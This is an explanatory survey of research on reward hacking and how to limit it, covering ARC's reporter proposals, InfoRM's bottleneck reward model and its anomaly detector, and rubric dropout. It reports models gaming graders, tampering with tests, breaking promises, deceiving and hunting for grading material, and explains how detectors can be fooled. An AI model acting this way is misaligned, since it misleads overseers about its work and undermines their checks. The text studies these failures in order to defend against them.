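The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. Hiding the grader's preferences from the model would not have helped in this case. But honesty that depends on a belief about the grader may disappear when the model believes nobody is grading it.

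The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product. The trend towards following the grader also varied between tests. In a separate experiment on coding style, training the model gpt-oss-120b to game its rewards raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a second model, which had learned to game its rewards less thoroughly.

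Documents about gaming in general can have an effect too. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent when the documents described Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking, and fell to 3.5 per cent when they described Claude as never doing it. One of the other models showed no increase after training on the documents that described Claude as prone to it.

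Realistic further training removed most of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests, though weaker effects sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens of the first kind of document and 92 million of the second, and they name this large volume as a key limitation. Filtering discussions of reward hacking out of the training data might therefore help a little, and adding documents that describe good behaviour might help too.

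Hiding a grader's faults from a policy can delay gaming, but the policy may still find them by trial and error if it trains for long enough. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained learned to exploit most of the planted faults from their rewards alone. Where they did not, the researchers suspect that the rewarded feature was so rare in ordinary answers that the policy needed more time to find it. One fault rewarded a strict format that the model could produce only 66 per cent of the time even when asked for it, and after discovery the format's use spread more slowly than the other tricks did.

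Some models also look for the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints searched for or read grading material in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal interest in it. Developers can block access to a grading script, but a capable model may still be able to infer much of what the script checks from the task.

### Hiding part of the predictor's state from the reporter

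Entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) competition instead tried hiding part of the predictor's internal state from the reporter, without limiting what the reporter could know about people. If developers could hide what the footage will show but leave the events that caused it visible, only the translator could answer.

Limiting the number of variables that the reporter reads doesn't stop it from working out what people will believe, because that may take fewer variables than working out what is true. Some entrants proposed a more targeted penalty. An extra network, the reconstructor, would see the same variables as the reporter and try to predict parts of the footage, and the reporter would lose points whenever the reconstructor succeeded.

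But a reporter can predict what people will believe without being able to tell what the footage looks like. Suppose one variable records that an attempt to deceive the camera has worked. That variable may contain no information about the lighting, the angle or anything else in the picture, so the reconstructor fails. The reporter can still use it to predict that people will think the diamond is safe. If the translator needs variables that reveal more of the footage, it receives a larger penalty than the simulator.

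Another proposal was to give each of many reporters a random subset of the variables, in the hope that some would get enough to translate but too few to simulate. Suppose translation needs 300 particular variables, simulation needs three others, and each reporter gets each variable with a probability of 99 per cent. About 5 per cent of reporters then get all the variables they need to translate, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05, but 97 per cent of those reporters also get the three they need to simulate.

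Hiding more variables makes the problem worse. If each reporter has only a 90 per cent chance of seeing each variable, 73 per cent of reporters can still simulate, but the chance that a reporter can translate falls to about 2 in 100 trillion. ARC thought cleverer patterns of hiding might do better but would still face the same kind of counterexample.

Developers could instead hide parts of the input, such as a few minutes of footage, while the people who label the scene see all of it. The simulator would then have to predict whether those people had seen a clue that revealed the thief. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that predicts this as well as it can. Because developers keep only examples that people were confident about, it can also rule out possibilities that would have left them unsure. Inferring what is missing takes extra work, but a translator with the same incomplete input has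 to do it too, so if simulation was much simpler than translation before, it probably still is.

The last proposal was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter saw it. A separate network, the compressor, would write a summary that the reporter could use to answer a large set of questions. Developers would make the summary as small as possible, or penalise the compressor if another network could reconstruct the footage from it. A reporter that saw only the summary would have trouble working out exactly what people had seen, so answering honestly might be its best strategy.

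Here the compressor can simulate the person instead. It could predict what a person would believe about all the questions, then store those answers in as few bits as possible. The summary would contain nothing about the footage beyond what the answers imply, so it would pass both tests, but it would also contain every mistake the person would make. Such a summary can be shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

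ARC took this proposal more seriously than many others because the dishonest strategy may take too much computation. The most direct way to find the best summary is to consider every possible world the answers could describe. With 100 independent yes-or-no questions, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations of answers. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but saying that one would always exist requires a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

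### A bottleneck inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea on ordinary reward models. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer before scoring it. An encoder turns the answer into a short list of numbers and adds random noise to them. A second, smaller network computes the score from the noisy numbers alone. InfoRM doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant feature in advance, unlike ODIN, which discards information about length.

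In theory, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers, $S$ is their compressed form and $Y$ is the choice a person made between them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts people's choices, and the second charges for keeping anything else. These quantities are hard to calculate, so the researchers maximise a substitute:

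$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta \big(\text{KL}_w + \text{KL}_l\big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, with $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of an answer's noisy numbers is from a fixed normal distribution shared by all answers.

Suppose the bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder gives one of its numbers this distribution for every answer, the number contains no information about the answer and its KL term is 0. If the encoder instead gives the number a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for some answer, the KL term is about 3.8. With $\beta = 0.01$, that takes 0.038 off the objective, so storing this information raises the objective only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than 0.038.

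The bottleneck therefore removes details that don't help to predict human choices, such as a quirk that appeared in a few training examples. It is less likely to remove a misleading feature that does help. For example, people tend to prefer longer answers, so the bottleneck may well keep information about length. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested the 2024 version of InfoRM on a bias that went along with better answers. InfoRM slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it, and answers also improved less.

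Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with ordinary reward models built on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was about the same on new comparisons from the training datasets, but InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate on RewardBench, which has different kinds of questions. These results fit the idea that the bottleneck removes details that don't carry over to new data.

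The differences were larger after training. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty on the policy, the answers improved and then clearly deteriorated. InfoRM prevented this decline on helpfulness prompts but only reduced it on harmlessness prompts. A second method, which uses the bottleneck to detect gaming, reduced it further.

### Detecting gaming as unusual compressed answers

The detector compares the compressed answers with those of the policy before reinforcement learning. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction:

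$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is the compressed answer, $\mu$ is the average compressed answer before training, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that describes the spread. Suppose each compressed answer has only two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer 4 units from the average in the first number is at a distance of 0.4, which is ordinary. An answer 4 units from the average in the second is at a distance of 4, and a distance that large would happen by chance about three times in 10,000.

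Miao and colleagues flag an answer if a distance as large as its own would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. In training with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low early on, then rose sharply as gaming began. The answers that GPT-4 identified as gamed also lay far from the rest. The method did not work with the internal representations of an ordinary reward model, where unusual answers were often not gamed.

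The detector measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is bad. It could therefore flag a policy that found a new and better way to answer, and it would miss a trick that left the compressed numbers looking ordinary. The researchers also told GPT-4 to look for known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the comparison provides little evidence about kinds of gaming that nobody has described.

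To discourage unusual answers, they lower the reward during training by a multiple of the distance. This works somewhat like a KL penalty, but it lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the compressed answer stays near the cloud. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers on a test of harmlessness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | InfoRM against ordinary reward model | InfoRM against ordinary with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against ordinary with KL penalty |
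|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6% to 7.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6% to 9.5% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7% to 5.9% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2% to 6.5% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

The first column overstates the bottleneck's advantage, because few developers would train against an ordinary reward model with no restraint on the policy. Against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, the bottleneck alone won with two language models and lost with the other two. With the distance penalty added, it won with all four. On the helpfulness test, the bottleneck alone won in every case, by 62 to 71 per cent against 9 to 15 per cent.

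All these win rates come from GPT-4, which also identified the gamed answers. Miao and colleagues had no gold reward model to compare against. If the bottleneck kept features that both the human labellers and GPT-4 overrate, those features would count as quality in these tests.

### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, hides information from the policy instead of the evaluator. At every training step, the method leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. The reward is the usual weighted share of criteria met, computed over the remaining criteria, of which there are always at least three. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one pass, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

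The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same prompt, and all 16 are scored with the same reduced rubric. Otherwise an answer might score higher only because its criteria were easier. A new subset of criteria is drawn at the next step.

On average, dropout doesn't make a trick less profitable compared with good work. Let $u$ be how far an answer's weighted points are above the average for its prompt. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead on the reduced rubric, $\tilde{u}$, has

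$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde{u}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on that criterion. Every lead shrinks by the same factor on average, but a lead that depends on one criterion becomes much less steady.

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion is independently left out half the time, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead at half of all steps and the second at only one step in 16. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

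They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, which supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the held-out judge. Both judges also graded the policies' answers to other sets of questions. The table gives the largest policy's average scores over steps 400 to 600. The gap is how many points higher the training judge scored the answers than the held-out judge did.

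| Share of criteria left out | Held-out score, medicine | Gap, medicine | Held-out score, science | Gap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout helped clearly in science and slightly in medicine, but a large gap remained in both. It mostly slowed the decline after the policy's peak. Without dropout, the held-out score in science fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out. The peaks differed much less, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it in science, and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but finding the peak takes a held-out judge, and the one used here cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

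Leaving out too many criteria defeats the purpose of the rubric. With about 60 per cent of the medical criteria removed, the held-out score was 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers produced an even lower score, 27.0. The researchers suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

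Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one can still reward a trick when the other drops out. If two criteria measure the same thing and each drops out independently half the time, both are missing at only a quarter of the steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so both would be missing half the time. In the paper's comparisons, this raised the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

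The largest of those gains shows how uncertain the smaller differences are. It came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, the only one for which the researchers ran each kind of dropout twice. Block Dropout scored higher in one pair of runs (25.9 to 23.1), but ordinary dropout scored higher in the other (26.2 to 25.1). The two runs with ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points, more than any benefit from dropout in medicine, and one of them scored no better than the run without dropout (23.2). The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it too comes from one run of each kind.

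Dropout hides which criteria will count next, even when the method is known. But a policy can still score well if it has a trick for every criterion, or one trick that fools the judge on most of them. At step 600, the training judge still credited the largest medical policy with 37.9 per cent of criteria that the held-out judge rejected, compared with 41.5 per cent without dropout. The held-out judge also graded against rubrics, so its scores can't show whether the answers had got worse in ways that no criterion mentioned.
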